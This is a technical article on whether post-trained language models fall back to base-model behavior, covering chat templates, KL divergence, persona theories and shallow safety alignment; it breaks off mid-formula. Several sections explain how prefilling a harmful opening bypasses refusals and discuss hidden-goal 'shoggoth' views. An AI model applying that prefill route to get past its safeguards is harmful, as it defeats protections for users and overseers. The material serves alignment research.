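# Reversion of post-trained language models to base-model behavior at inference time

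## What base models and post-trained models are, and what counts as reversion

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next piece of it. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are trained in two rounds. In the first, a developer trains the network to predict text of all kinds, including books, web pages, code and forum threads. In the second, which is far smaller, the developer trains it to reply to users as a helpful assistant. The finished model usually stays in that role, but some inputs make it produce text that looks as if the second round had never happened, such as a fragment of a web page or the middle of a computer program.

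Reversion is this return to the earlier behavior at inference time, when the model is running and its weights (the numbers learned in training) don't change. Researchers disagree about what it implies. The second round of training may leave the old behavior in place but block it. It may instead destroy most of the old behavior, in which case the odd outputs are something else. Or it may only make the old behavior improbable in the situations where people ordinarily use these models.

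### Predicting text and answering users

Language models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model receives the beginning of a document and assigns a probability to each possible next token. The training program then adjusts the model's weights to make the actual next token more probable. To generate text, a program draws one token from the model's probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again. A base model is one that has only been pretrained, which is how *Position* (2025), a paper on testing such models for reasoning, defines the term.

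Post-training is all the training that comes after pretraining. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer collects requests paired with good replies and trains the model to predict the replies. The task is still next-token prediction, and only the data differ. In preference training, each example contains a prompt, a preferred reply and a rejected one, and training raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own replies, a scorer rates them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The scorer may be a second network that predicts which reply human raters would prefer, or a program that checks whether the answer to a math problem is right.

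Post-training uses far less data than pretraining. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (Barbero, Gu and colleagues, 2025) gives the figures for OLMo 2, an open model whose makers published its training data: 22.4 terabytes of pretraining text, then 939,000 examples for supervised fine-tuning, 378,000 for preference training and about 30,000 for reinforcement learning. This difference is a reason to ask how much of what the model learned in pretraining survives post-training, but it doesn't show that most of it does, because a small amount of training can change a model a good deal.

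The University of New Mexico's *How language models are trained* (2026) shows how post-training changes behavior by comparing the base and instruct versions of Ministral-3-8B, a small model from the French company Mistral. One prompt was "List three causes of World War I." The base model continued it as a page from a homework-help site, with the asker's name and user number, a date in November 2013, a heading for the one answer, and an answerer's name with a timestamp five minutes later. The instruct version treated the prompts as requests and answered them, addressing the user and formatting its replies with headers, bold type and numbered lists.

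A base model can produce the correct answer to a question, but it tends to keep going afterward. In an example from the RLHF Book's *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, Llama 3.1 405B Base correctly completes "The president of the United States in 2006 was" with George W. Bush, then goes on to the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona.

Real base models also don't fit the definition exactly, because their training data can include assistant-style text. Many developers now add a phase called midtraining between pretraining and post-training, and *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the data for this phase often include text formatted as instructions and responses. Chatbot output has also spread across the web. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) leaves open the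 possibility that the Llama and Mistral base models learned from other models' writing, and treats davinci-002, an older OpenAI model, as relatively free of it. A recent base model may therefore occasionally write like an assistant without any post-training. For this reason, the relevant comparison is always with the paired base model, the one from which a given post-trained model was made, rather than with an ideal generator of human web text.

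### The chat template and prefill

A chat model still only continues a sequence of tokens, as Hugging Face's guide for programmers, *Chat templates*, explains. The chat template represents a conversation as such a sequence, using special tokens and a layout that mark the system's instructions, the user's turns and the assistant's turns. Software turns the whole conversation into one string, adds the marker that opens an assistant turn, and lets the model continue. Without that marker, the model may go on writing the user's message.

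Developers typically introduce the chat template's special tokens only in post-training. The template is therefore a very strong cue for assistant behavior, since it appears in nearly all of the model's training data as an assistant and almost none of its earlier data. The same tokens can be meaningless to a base model. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) gave chat-formatted prompts to the base version of Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, and got token-level gibberish.

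The Ministral demonstration gave the base model plain text and the instruct model the template, so the difference in behavior could come from either the weights or the format. *As a Language Model* (Maczan, 2026) also tested instruct models without the template. Eight base models and their instruct versions, none above 9 billion parameters, responded to prompts about themselves. The base models got the prompts as plain text, and the instruct models got them both as plain text and inside the template. Another language model judged the replies. Denials of the "I'm just a language model" sort appeared in 12% of the base models' replies, 36% of the instruct models' replies without the template, and 53% with it. The habit therefore depends partly on the format and partly on the weights.

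In the same experiment, claims to feel or experience something appeared in 5.5% of the base models' replies, 1% of the instruct models' replies with the template, and 15% of the instruct models' replies without it. Removing the template raised the instruct models' rate well above that of the base models. A change of context can thus move a model out of its usual role without returning it to base-model behavior.

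Prefill is text that someone places at the start of the model's own reply, which the model must then continue. In Hugging Face's example, the programmer opens a record in the data format JSON and the model fills in the rest. Prefill is useful for studying reversion because the model skips the opening tokens of its reply, where an assistant would ordinarily establish what kind of reply it will give. Access to prefill is shrinking. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform* release notes, the company stopped supporting it on its newest models starting with Claude Opus 4.6 on February 5, 2026, and according to Anthropic's *Claude API errors*, Claude 4.6 and later models reject any request that uses it. Anyone who runs a model with public weights can still prefill its replies with any text.

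### Three tests of reversion

A post-trained model's output counts as reversion when it is closer to what the paired base model would produce in the same context than to the post-trained model's usual assistant replies. The weakest evidence of reversion is that the output looks like web text. Stronger evidence is that the post-trained model assigns the text probabilities close to the paired base model's, and the strongest is that the output reproduces pretraining text word for word.

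Output that resembles web text is weak evidence of reversion, because a model can produce it for several other reasons. The most obvious is imitation. If a user asks an assistant for a forum thread from 2009, typos included, it will write one because post-training taught it to follow instructions.

A model can also break down. Maczan altered the internal activity of three instruct models by adding a fixed vector to it as they generated text. At strength 2, under 1% of the output was broken; at strength 3 it was 15%, and at strength 6 all of it. A reader who saw only the broken output might say that the assistant had fallen away and the raw model was showing through. But the raw model, given input it can parse, is fluent. The Ministral homework page is well-formed from top to bottom. (Repetition loops are a harder case. Base models do fall into them when sampling sticks to the most probable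 tokens, so a loop on its own doesn't settle the matter either way.)

A post-trained model can play another character without reverting to base-model behavior. In an example from Hugging Face's guide, a chat model instructed to talk like a pirate still answers the user's question, explaining that humans cannot eat helicopters. A model can also move away from the Assistant persona, the character it plays by default, without being instructed to. When this happens gradually over a conversation, it is called persona drift. Researchers have to measure whether the drift leads to another conversational character or to base-model text.

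The probability test takes more equipment. The researcher feeds one and the same text to the post-trained model and to its paired base model, and at each position compares the probabilities the two assign to the next token. The usual yardstick is per-token KL divergence (for Kullback–Leibler), which Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, apply to pairs of this kind. With p for the post-trained model's probabilities and q for the base model's, it is

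D(p‖q) = Σ p(v) × [ln p(v) − ln q(v)],

summed over every token v in the vocabulary.

Suppose the vocabulary has just two tokens. If the post-trained model gives them probabilities (0.9, 0.1) and the base model gives them (0.1, 0.9), the divergence is 0.9 × ln 9 − 0.1 × ln 9, or about 1.76 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). If the post-trained model instead gives (0.70, 0.30) and the base model (0.65, 0.35), the divergence is about 0.006 nats. An observer shown independent draws from the post-trained model at that position would need about two tokens on average in the first case, and more than five hundred in the second, before the odds reached 20 to 1 that they came from that model and not the base model.

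Base rank, a cruder measure, is the position of the post-trained model's token when the base model's candidate tokens are ranked by probability. If the post-trained model always picks its most probable token, the base rank is 2 in the first case and 1 in the second.

KL divergence figures from different papers are hard to compare, partly because the measure depends on direction. The formula weights each token by the first model's probabilities, so the divergence between (0.99, 0.01) and (0.5, 0.5) is 0.64 nats one way and 1.61 the other. *Features as Rewards* (2026) handles this by using the model that wrote the text as the first model. KL divergence also has no upper limit. It becomes infinite if the second model gives zero probability to a token that the first model could produce, which happens easily when researchers cut off improbable tokens to save memory. For these reasons, *Sparse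 but Critical* (2026) uses Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the two models' KL divergences from the mean of their distributions. It is the same in both directions and never exceeds ln 2, about 0.69.

A low divergence between a post-trained model and its base model does not by itself show reversion, because the two models agree at many positions in ordinary text. Both will continue "The capital of France is" with "Paris", for example, whatever post-training did. Researchers also need to measure the divergence during the post-trained model's ordinary replies, and reversion appears as a clear fall from that level. The divergence will not necessarily fall to zero, even on text unrelated to assistants, because models trained with human feedback predict ordinary documents worse than their base models do, as Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) found in *Predicting vs. Acting*.

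Word-for-word reproduction of pretraining text is the strongest test of reversion, since a long exact match is very hard to explain as imitation, breakdown or role-play. The match counts only if nobody asked for the text (an assistant might quote a famous speech on request) and the passage comes from the pretraining corpus. Memorized post-training data doesn't count. For example, when Barbero and colleagues gave OLMo 2 only the opening tokens of its chat template, it generated questions and answers nearly identical to items in its post-training data. The test can also miss reversion, because most of what a base model writes is new text and a model could revert completely without reciting anything.

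### Suppression, removal and selection

Even if a model passes one of the stronger tests, different accounts could explain what post-training had done to it, and they lead to different predictions.

On the suppression reading, base-model behavior stays in the weights, and post-training adds something that blocks it in ordinary contexts. On the removal reading, post-training destroys the behavior, so no input can bring it back without new training. On the selection reading, the base model could already produce many characters and kinds of document, and post-training determines which appear by default. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) is the best-known version of the selection reading.

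| Reading | With a changed context | In internal representations | Under further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppression | Base-like text returns once the input gets past the block | The base model's features are intact, with an added mechanism that holds some of them down | A little training breaks the block, and the old behavior returns almost at once |
| Removal | No input brings the behavior back | The features behind the behavior are gone or overwritten | The behavior returns about as slowly as a model would learn it new |
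| Selection | Input that implies another speaker or document brings out that speaker or document | The features are the same, and a different set is active by default | A little training shifts the default character, and the shift spreads to unrelated behavior |

Removal is the easiest of the three to refute, because a single input that brings a behavior back shows that the behavior was not removed. It is also the hardest to establish. Even after a hundred inputs fail, another might work, so the case for removal has to rely on the last two columns. Li and colleagues offer evidence of that sort. They trained both models in each pair further on the training portions of the text collections used for testing, and the models trained with human feedback still predicted that kind of text worse than their base models did. This is evidence of lasting change, but it falls well short of showing that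 the behavior is gone, because a model that predicts web pages somewhat worse than its base model may still be able to write one.

Telling suppression from selection is harder, because under both, the old behavior survives. They differ over whether something blocks it. Shallow alignment, which Qi and colleagues proposed as an account of safety training, is a concrete form of suppression in which post-training changes the output distribution mainly over the first few tokens of a reply, enough to start a refusal. If that is right, paired models should diverge a lot at the start of a reply and little later on, and a prefill that skips the start should be enough to get past the block. Under selection, the first tokens matter only as evidence about who is speaking, and that evidence could come from anywhere in the context, such as a page of source code with no conversation in it.

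Accounts of selection also differ in how strongly they say post-training favors the Assistant. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes an older "simulator" view, which treats every character, including the Assistant, as a temporary product of the prompt, and the view of Marks and colleagues, who give the Assistant a privileged place after post-training. The more privileged the Assistant is, the harder it should be for context alone to dislodge it. At the extreme, selection becomes hard to distinguish from a block.

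A single reading may not fit all of a model's behaviors. The disclaimers Maczan studied weakened when the chat template was removed, as expected under both the suppression and selection readings. By contrast, *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) finds that the tendency to abandon an answer when the user pushes back in conversation comes from post-training. In a control that ran every model in both the base format and the chat template, the template neither created the behavior nor removed it. In this case, post-training changed the weights in a way that switching formats does not undo, so reversion has to be judged separately for each behavior.

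## Why training theory predicts that base-model behavior survives

The exact solution to the standard objective for preference training multiplies each of the earlier model's probabilities by a factor that depends on the reward. This is a theoretical reason to expect base-model behavior to outlast post-training, but a limited one, because the solution covers only part of post-training and real training doesn't fully reach it.

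### The formula for preference training

If developers trained a model only to earn as much reward as possible, the ideal result would be useless as a language model. It would put all of its probability on the single highest-scoring text, as Korbak, Perez and Buckley point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022). Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from a fixed earlier model, called the reference model. For each prompt, training then maximizes

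average reward − β × KL(policy‖reference).

The policy is the model in training, and the KL divergence here compares the two models' probabilities for whole replies. The number β (beta) sets how much extra reward it takes to justify a given move away from the reference. The policy that maximizes this expression is

policy(y|x) = reference(y|x) × exp(reward(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Here x is the prompt and y is a complete reply. Reference(y|x) is the probability that the reference model gives the reply, and reward(x, y) is the reply's score. Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities of all replies add up to 1.

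The formula follows because, at the maximum, shifting a little probability from one reply to another can't raise the total. The quantity reward(x, y) − β × ln[policy(y|x)/reference(y|x)] must therefore be the same for every reply, and solving for the policy gives the formula. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) says this kind of training "preserves the base policy while exponentially tilting it by the reward." The solution is the same whether the reward comes from human preferences or from a program that checks answers, as *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes. Physicists knew it as the Boltzmann distribution long before language models existed, and according to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), language-model researchers largely rediscovered it on their own.

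Suppose the reference model is 1.5 times as likely to give an unwanted reply to some prompt as a good one. The good reply scores 5 points higher, and β is 0.5. Training multiplies the odds of 1.5 to 1 by exp(−5/0.5), or about 0.000045, which lowers them to about 7 in 100,000. A user would rarely see the unwanted reply, but a service that handled a million such prompts would produce it about 70 times.

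Odds above zero can still be too small to matter. With β at 0.1, the same reward gap would leave odds of about 3 in 10²², and nobody would ever see the reply. Context matters more for reversion, because the reward multiplies the reference model's odds, which vary with it. If the reference model's odds in some other context were a million to 1 in favor of the unwanted reply, the trained model's odds would still be about 45 to 1 in favor, with the reward gap at 5 and β at 0.5.

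The formula can also describe removal, but only with an infinite penalty, because a finite reward can't reduce a text's probability to zero. Korbak and colleagues give the example of a dialogue system that must never curse. Its target distribution assigns zero probability to every text with a curse word and leaves the relative probabilities of all other texts unchanged.

### Why later tokens can stay the same

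The formula also has a consequence for where in a reply the changes fall. Split the reply into its first k tokens, a, and the rest, b, and suppose that the reward depends only on a. An example would be a reward that checks only whether the reply opens with a refusal. Then

policy(a, b|x) = reference(a|x) × reference(b|x, a) × exp(reward(x, a)/β) / Z(x).

Once the opening a is fixed, every factor except reference(b|x, a) is the same for all continuations. Those factors cancel when the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1, which leaves

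policy(b|x, a) = reference(b|x, a).

After the first k tokens, the trained model's distribution is identical to the reference model's. Training has changed only which openings are likely, so anyone who supplies an unlikely opening gets the reference model's continuation.

But real rewards usually score the whole reply, and then the factors don't cancel. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) gives the token-by-token form of the ideal policy, which multiplies each candidate token's reference probability by a factor reflecting the rewards of the replies that could follow. Suppose a reply has opened badly, and the reference model would turn back to a refusal one time in a thousand. With the same reward gap of 5 and β of 0.5, the ideal policy would favor turning back by about 22 to 1, so it would usually recover from the bad opening.

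Training may never reach that point, because it mostly uses the model's own replies. Qi and colleagues argue that once a model has learned to open with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening, so it receives almost no penalty for what it would write after one. In the example above, 30,000 sampled replies would include about two unwanted ones. Supervised fine-tuning has the same gap because people who write example replies don't naturally begin a harmful answer and then refuse to finish it.

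Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, derives a related result from the training updates. Young assumes a score for the harm in a whole reply and calculates how much each token position contributes to the gradient, the direction in which training adjusts the weights. That contribution depends on how strongly the choice of token at that position affects the expected harm. If the first k tokens fully determine the harm, later positions contribute exactly zero.

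Young concludes that standard objectives cannot produce deep alignment, however well developers optimize them. This is too strong as a general claim because it assumes that a reply's opening determines how harmful the whole reply is. A reply that starts harmfully and then becomes safe is less harmful than one that stays harmful. The assumption is more realistic for a trained model's ordinary replies, where an opening refusal nearly always continues as a refusal.

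Post-training can still change later tokens as a side effect, because the network uses the same weights at every position. Under Young's assumptions, these changes are unrelated to harm. Young therefore predicts that, deep into a harmful reply, a post-trained model may differ from its base model without being any more likely to return to a safe answer. A test of shallow alignment therefore needs to measure how likely the model is to return to a safe answer, as well as how far it diverges from the base model. Qi and colleagues found that this divergence is concentrated in the first few tokens.

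Developers can change a model's behavior at later positions by training on those positions directly. Young analyzes an added penalty for failing to recover after a harmful opening that someone else wrote. At a given position, the penalty adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of a recovery token, such as "Sorry". If the base model gives such tokens a probability of 1% and the penalty adds 5 to the log-odds, the probability rises to about 60%.

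*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) proposes a broader cause, which is that early tokens receive stronger training signals in both supervised fine-tuning and preference training. If so, the imbalance would not be specific to safety rewards.

### Where real training departs from the formula

The reference model is usually the model after supervised fine-tuning, not the base model, as Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*. The formula therefore protects base-model behavior only to the extent that supervised fine-tuning left it in place. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning has no KL penalty, and its ideal solution is to reproduce the example replies exactly. That solution would give any kind of reply missing from the examples a probability of zero, which would remove it for the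 prompts in the examples. Real fine-tuning stops well short of this, but the formula doesn't show how far short.

The choice of training prompts also matters, because training averages both the reward and the penalty over those prompts, most of which are conversations. If a user later supplies a page of source code with no chat template, neither term has ever applied to that input, and the formula doesn't determine what the model will do. It may continue the page as its base model would, because nothing trained it to do otherwise, or changes learned from conversations may also affect how it continues the page.

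Training also can't reward a reply that the model never produces. Clay and colleagues trained models to output a movie quotation and rewarded only the complete text. Qwen2-7B, which started with about a 3.5% chance of producing it, succeeded after about 40 steps without progress. Qwen3-1.7B started at about 0.5% and never learned it. When near misses earned partial credit, however, models could learn behavior that had been almost absent. Post-training with a detailed enough reward can therefore teach something new, not just reweight what the base model already does.

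### Fine-tuning as conditioning

Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayesian inference, the standard rule for updating beliefs on evidence. The reference model's probabilities are the prior, the reward is the evidence, and the trained model approximates the updated probabilities. But the update applies to the replies to a given prompt, so it doesn't explain how training on one prompt changes the replies to another.

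The "fine-tuning as conditioning" view fills this gap by moving the update to the hidden source of the text. To predict a document well, a base model has to infer who probably wrote it and in what setting. Each training example is then evidence about the author of the Assistant's replies. In symbols, for a hypothesis h about that author,

P(h|examples) ∝ P(h) × P(replies|prompts, h).

Suppose one hypothesis, "a careful and polite expert", begins at odds of 1 to 1,000 against a rival, but assigns each training reply twice the probability that the rival does. After 20 independent examples, its odds are about 1,000 to 1 in favor. The rival still has a small probability, so enough contrary evidence in a prompt could make it the more likely hypothesis again. The Bayesian account of long prompts full of examples is based on this possibility.

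This view explains some otherwise strange results that Marks and colleagues collect. In one, researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds, and it then said that the United States has 38 states. Both the bird names and the number of states fit a writer from the nineteenth century. In another, researchers trained a model on statements that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so.

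Marks and colleagues nevertheless consider it somewhat too strong to say that fine-tuning is only conditioning. If it were, a post-trained model would still be a pure predictor of text, with revised probabilities for what kind of text it was processing. As evidence against this, they cite internal features that appear only after post-training, and signs of the Assistant's preferences in text that the Assistant isn't supposed to be writing.

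### The persona selection model and its rivals

The broader idea is older than ChatGPT. In September 2022 the pseudonymous writer Janus published the essay "Simulators". As Astral Codex Ten's *Janus Simulators* recounts, Janus argued that GPT was a simulator, which can produce characters with goals without having those goals itself. Earlier writers on AI safety had expected an agent that pursues a goal, a genie that carries out orders or an oracle that answers questions. Marks and colleagues credit "Simulators" and nostalgebraist's "the void" (2025), among other works, as forerunners of their persona selection model.

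That model is a version of the selection reading, in which the base model can already simulate many characters. It adds that post-training examples serve as evidence about one of these characters, the Assistant, and refine it. The Assistant's traits then largely determine how the product behaves. Post-training still leaves a range of possible Assistants, and the context of a conversation can shift the language model among them. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) similarly describes the Assistant as a blend of voices from the pretraining data, "lightly anchored by post-training."

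The persona selection model is compatible with a network sometimes breaking character. Marks and colleagues accept that some inputs make post-trained models write like base models, and they interpret these cases as the network no longer simulating the Assistant. They leave open whether anything in the network apart from its characters is goal-directed, and describe a range of possible answers.

On the "operating system" view, the network is like a neutral simulation engine, and any goals belong to the characters it simulates. Outside the Assistant's turns, it should continue the text plausibly, much as the base model would. A looser version of this view allows small additions, such as a filter that blocks certain content everywhere. It also allows the Assistant's traits to leak into other text.

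On the "router" view, post-training adds a simple mechanism that chooses which character to simulate. Marks and colleagues give the example of a network that can simulate Alice, whose knowledge runs through 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. If a developer trains the model to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics, it could learn either to make Alice lie or to switch to Bob whenever the subject comes up. In the second case, the model would seem to have lost the knowledge, but a context that brought Alice back would recover it. Because the router is trained on conversations, its choices in other contexts could be erratic, but the output should still read like the work of some character or author.

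On the "shoggoth" view, named after a fictional monster, the network has alien goals and plays the Assistant only as a means to them. In an unfamiliar setting, it could stop playing any character and pursue those goals openly. The goals might then show in text outside the Assistant's voice.

Marks and colleagues report that completions outside conversations usually resemble a base model's, which they count as evidence against strong versions of the shoggoth view. The exceptions are harder to interpret. In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued a user's turn in a way that favored the task the Assistant would rather do. On the operating system view, the Assistant's preferences leaked into the user's turn, while on the shoggoth view, the network itself has acquired similar preferences. Marks and colleagues don't think these observations settle which view is right.

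### Changing what the base model learns

If post-training mainly selects from what pretraining provides, changing the pretraining text should change the finished assistant. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) tested this by training four 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. The first received ordinary web text, and the second received the same kind of text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two received ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents. One model's documents showed AI systems behaving well in high-stakes situations, and the other's showed them behaving badly. The researchers then asked each model what an AI assistant would do in thousands of scenarios, each with one aligned and one misaligned option.

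Before post-training, the model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned option 45% of the time. The rate was 31% for the filtered model, 51% for the model with extra documents about bad behavior, and 9% for the one with extra documents about good behavior. The documents about good behavior also lowered the rate from 40% to 6% on questions that the researchers had not used to write them.

The difference in pretraining still affected the models' behavior after they all received identical post-training. With a system prompt asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model pretrained on ordinary text chose the misaligned option 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model whose pretraining included text about good behavior.

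One result fits the theory badly. After post-training, the model trained on text about bad behavior chose the misaligned option less often than the model trained on ordinary text, although it had chosen that option more often before. The formula implies that post-training with the same reward and β multiplies both models' odds by the same factor, which would have kept their order the same on each question. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make that behavior easier for post-training to target. Their post-training focused more on misuse, such as requests for dangerous information, than on the deception and power-seeking in the questions, so it was a weak test of whether the effect would last.

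The effects were much smaller in a test with heavier post-training. For OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026), researchers trained a model similar to the company's o4-mini reasoning model on about 340 million tokens of the same synthetic documents. They then gave it reinforcement learning on math, coding and reasoning tasks, without safety training. On the questions from Tice and colleagues, the good and bad documents still had the expected effects, but smaller ones. In most tests of realistic conversations, the two kinds of document led to similar results, and in tests of the model as an agent their average effects were indistinguishable.

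*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) helps explain when earlier training matters. The researchers trained models with up to 110 billion parameters on documents about dispatchers who choose crews for trading ships, either by following a charter of rules or by maximizing profit. They then trained the models on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice. When the motives later conflicted, a model trained on 190 million tokens about the charter followed it 90% of the time. But when the researchers replaced just 164 of the examples with ones that favored profit over the charter, the rate fell to 13%.

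This result is roughly what conditioning predicts. An example that fits both motives equally well doesn't help distinguish between them, so the 164 decisive examples provided nearly all the evidence. The model also kept its knowledge of the charter, and in conversation it still described and endorsed the rules about as often as the model whose examples were all ambiguous. A small amount of post-training can thus reverse a behavior while leaving intact the base-model knowledge it had followed from.

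### Whether larger post-training will change the picture

Marks and colleagues are not sure their account will hold as post-training grows. The account depends partly on the idea that post-training mostly draws out abilities the base model already has, and the evidence for that is mixed. They cite one study in which models struggled to learn encryption schemes rare in pretraining data, and another in which small models seemed to learn to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch. More post-training also gives a network more opportunity to develop goal-directed behavior that belongs to no character, and generally makes it less like its base model.

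Developers substantially expanded post-training in 2025, but Marks and colleagues have the intuitive impression that their model did not become a worse guide to how assistants behave. They think it could plausibly remain as useful as it has been or become much less useful.

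## Comparing paired models token by token

If post-training mainly changes how a reply opens, the change should be visible when a post-trained model and its base model process the same text. Researchers have made this comparison since 2023 and have generally found that the two models agree at most positions and differ most near the start of the reply. This result is easy to overinterpret because at least one of the models is continuing text that it probably wouldn't have written.

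### Ranking one model's tokens with the other

The method comes from *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023), which set out to test the "superficial alignment hypothesis", the idea that post-training may teach a model little more than a format for talking to users. *LIMA*, another 2023 paper, had proposed the hypothesis after only 1,000 training examples turned a base model into a good assistant. Lin and colleagues considered that result indirect support and looked for more direct evidence.

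They first had a post-trained model answer a question by greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step. Then, for each position in the answer, they gave the base model the question and the answer up to that point, and recorded the base rank of the token that the post-trained model had chosen next. A position counted as unshifted if the base rank was 1, meaning both models had the same first choice, marginal if it was 2 or 3, and shifted if it was 4 or more.

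The post-trained model generates every token in this procedure. Even where the base model ranks a different token first, its context for the next comparison contains the post-trained model's token.

For Llama-2-7B and its chat version, an average of 77.7% of positions across 1,000 questions were unshifted, 14.5% were marginal, and 7.8% were shifted. Lin and colleagues give the shifted share as 5% to 7% across three pairs of models with about 7 billion parameters. In one pair (Llama-2 and its chat version), post-training included reinforcement learning from human feedback. In the other two (Llama-2 with Vicuna, and Mistral with Mistral-Instruct), it consisted only of supervised fine-tuning.

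The shifted tokens were mostly stylistic. They included "Thank" and "Hello" at the start of a reply, "However" and "cannot" in warnings and refusals, and the first piece of "Remember", which introduces a closing reminder. Facts usually appeared at unshifted positions. In one answer about a dog breed, the base model's first choices matched the name "Chihuahua" and most of the details about the dog's weight and length.

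The differences also shrank as the answers went on. The KL divergence fell, while the base model's probability for the chosen token rose close to 1 toward the end. Soon after the fifth token, the chosen token's average rank under the base model was below 5.

Base rank ignores changes in confidence. Suppose the base model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, and post-training changes them to 0.9 and 0.1. The position counts as unshifted, although sampling now produces the second token less than a quarter as often. Greedy decoding also produces only one answer per prompt, so the analysis doesn't cover the less likely replies that users get from sampling.

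### Larger models and other kinds of training

The models in that first analysis were small and are now old. Fei, Razeghi and Singh (2024), in *NUDGING*, repeated the comparison with larger models, Llama-2-70b and Gemma-2-27b, and with OLMo-7b. They wanted to predict where a base model and its post-trained version would disagree, and used 200 prompts from each of three sources: grade-school math problems, a general-knowledge test and a collection of open-ended instructions.

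The base model's uncertainty was a good predictor of where the two models differed. On the math problems, when Llama-2-70b's most probable token had a probability below 0.1, the chat model's first choice was different more than 90% of the time. Positions where the top token's probability was below 0.5 made up only 11% of the total but included over 80% of the shifted positions.

Post-training therefore seems mostly to settle choices where the base model was uncertain, and seldom to overturn a confident prediction. The formula for preference training gives a reason to expect this. If training multiplies the odds between two tokens by 10 in favor of the less likely one, odds of 5 to 1 become 1 to 2, but odds of 100 to 1 only fall to 10 to 1.

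Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026) compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning in *The Imitation Game*. They trained Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1-Distill models on reasoning problems they had built from programming contests. One version of each model learned to imitate worked solutions, and the other learned through GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to each problem and reinforces the better ones. The researchers then sorted token positions as Lin and colleagues had.

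| Comparison | Unshifted | Marginal | Shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B and its chat version (Lin and colleagues) | 77.7% | 14.5% | 7.8% |
| Before and after supervised fine-tuning (Zhang and colleagues) | 78.9% | 15.6% | 5.5% |
| Before and after GRPO (Zhang and colleagues) | 95.1% | 4.8% | 0.2% |

The words that shifted after fine-tuning included many from the wording of the training problems, such as "requested", "allowed" and "grid", while the few that shifted after GRPO were more often about calculation, such as "count", "sum" and "operation".

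The models that Zhang and colleagues started from had apparently been post-trained already, so the last two rows describe one further round of post-training and don't show that reinforcement learning leaves a base model nearly unchanged. Fine-tuning also used a peak learning rate five times as high as GRPO's and ran for about 1,500 updates before testing, compared with GRPO's 190. Some of the gap between the two methods may reflect how far each one moved the weights.

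GRPO shifted far fewer tokens than fine-tuning did, but it improved Qwen3-4B more on the researchers' own reasoning test. GRPO raised the model's score from 40.6% to 51.3%, while fine-tuning raised it only to 43.5%.

### Divergence on harmful answers

Lin and colleagues compared models on the assistant's own replies, but Qi and colleagues were studying safety training and needed text the assistant would refuse to write. They took 330 harmful instructions from a safety benchmark and had a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5-Turbo write a harmful answer to each. They ran Llama-2-7B, Gemma-7B and the chat versions of both over these answers, and calculated the per-token KL divergence between each chat model and its base model.

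In both pairs, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later on. A large difference at the first token is expected, because Llama-2-7B-Chat, when asked directly, begins 96.1% of its replies to these instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and the base model has no such tendency. The later drop is more informative. Once several tokens of a harmful answer are in place, the chat model's predictions are much closer to those of its base model, even though the chat model would almost never have reached that point by itself.

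This is better evidence of shallow alignment than Lin and colleagues' figures, because it comes from harmful answers rather than an assistant's ordinary replies. In an ordinary reply, the two models could agree on later tokens because the base model has picked up the assistant's manner from the text so far. A harmful answer has no assistant manner to pick up, so agreement on later tokens means that the chat model is continuing the answer much as its base model would.

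The two models still differ at later positions, though. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) reports that for Llama 3.1 8B, on instructions from the same benchmark, the divergence starts at about 1.8 and falls to about 0.5. If these figures are in nats, an observer would need about two tokens at the early positions to tell the post-trained model from its base model at odds of 20 to 1, and about six at the later ones, so the models are only slightly harder to tell apart there.

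A safeguard could still work even with a divergence of that size. Suppose that, at each token of a harmful answer, the post-trained model has a 5% chance of breaking off to refuse and the base model has a 0.01% chance. If the models otherwise agree, the divergence is only about 0.26 nats per token, yet the post-trained model would break off within 50 tokens about 92% of the time. Differences in punctuation and formatting could produce a divergence of 0.5 nats per token with no chance of a refusal, so KL divergence can't distinguish the two cases.

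### Why the early tokens take most of the change

Qi and colleagues' explanation is that training rarely covers the text after a harmful opening. In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) propose another explanation, that the base model can already continue a refusal once it has begun, so training has little left to teach at the later positions.

They call the property behind this autoregressive consistency. A base model has it on a set of texts if, for every text x in the set and every ε > 0, there is a position t_c such that

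p_base(x_{t+1} | x_1, …, x_t) > 1 − ε for all t > t_c.

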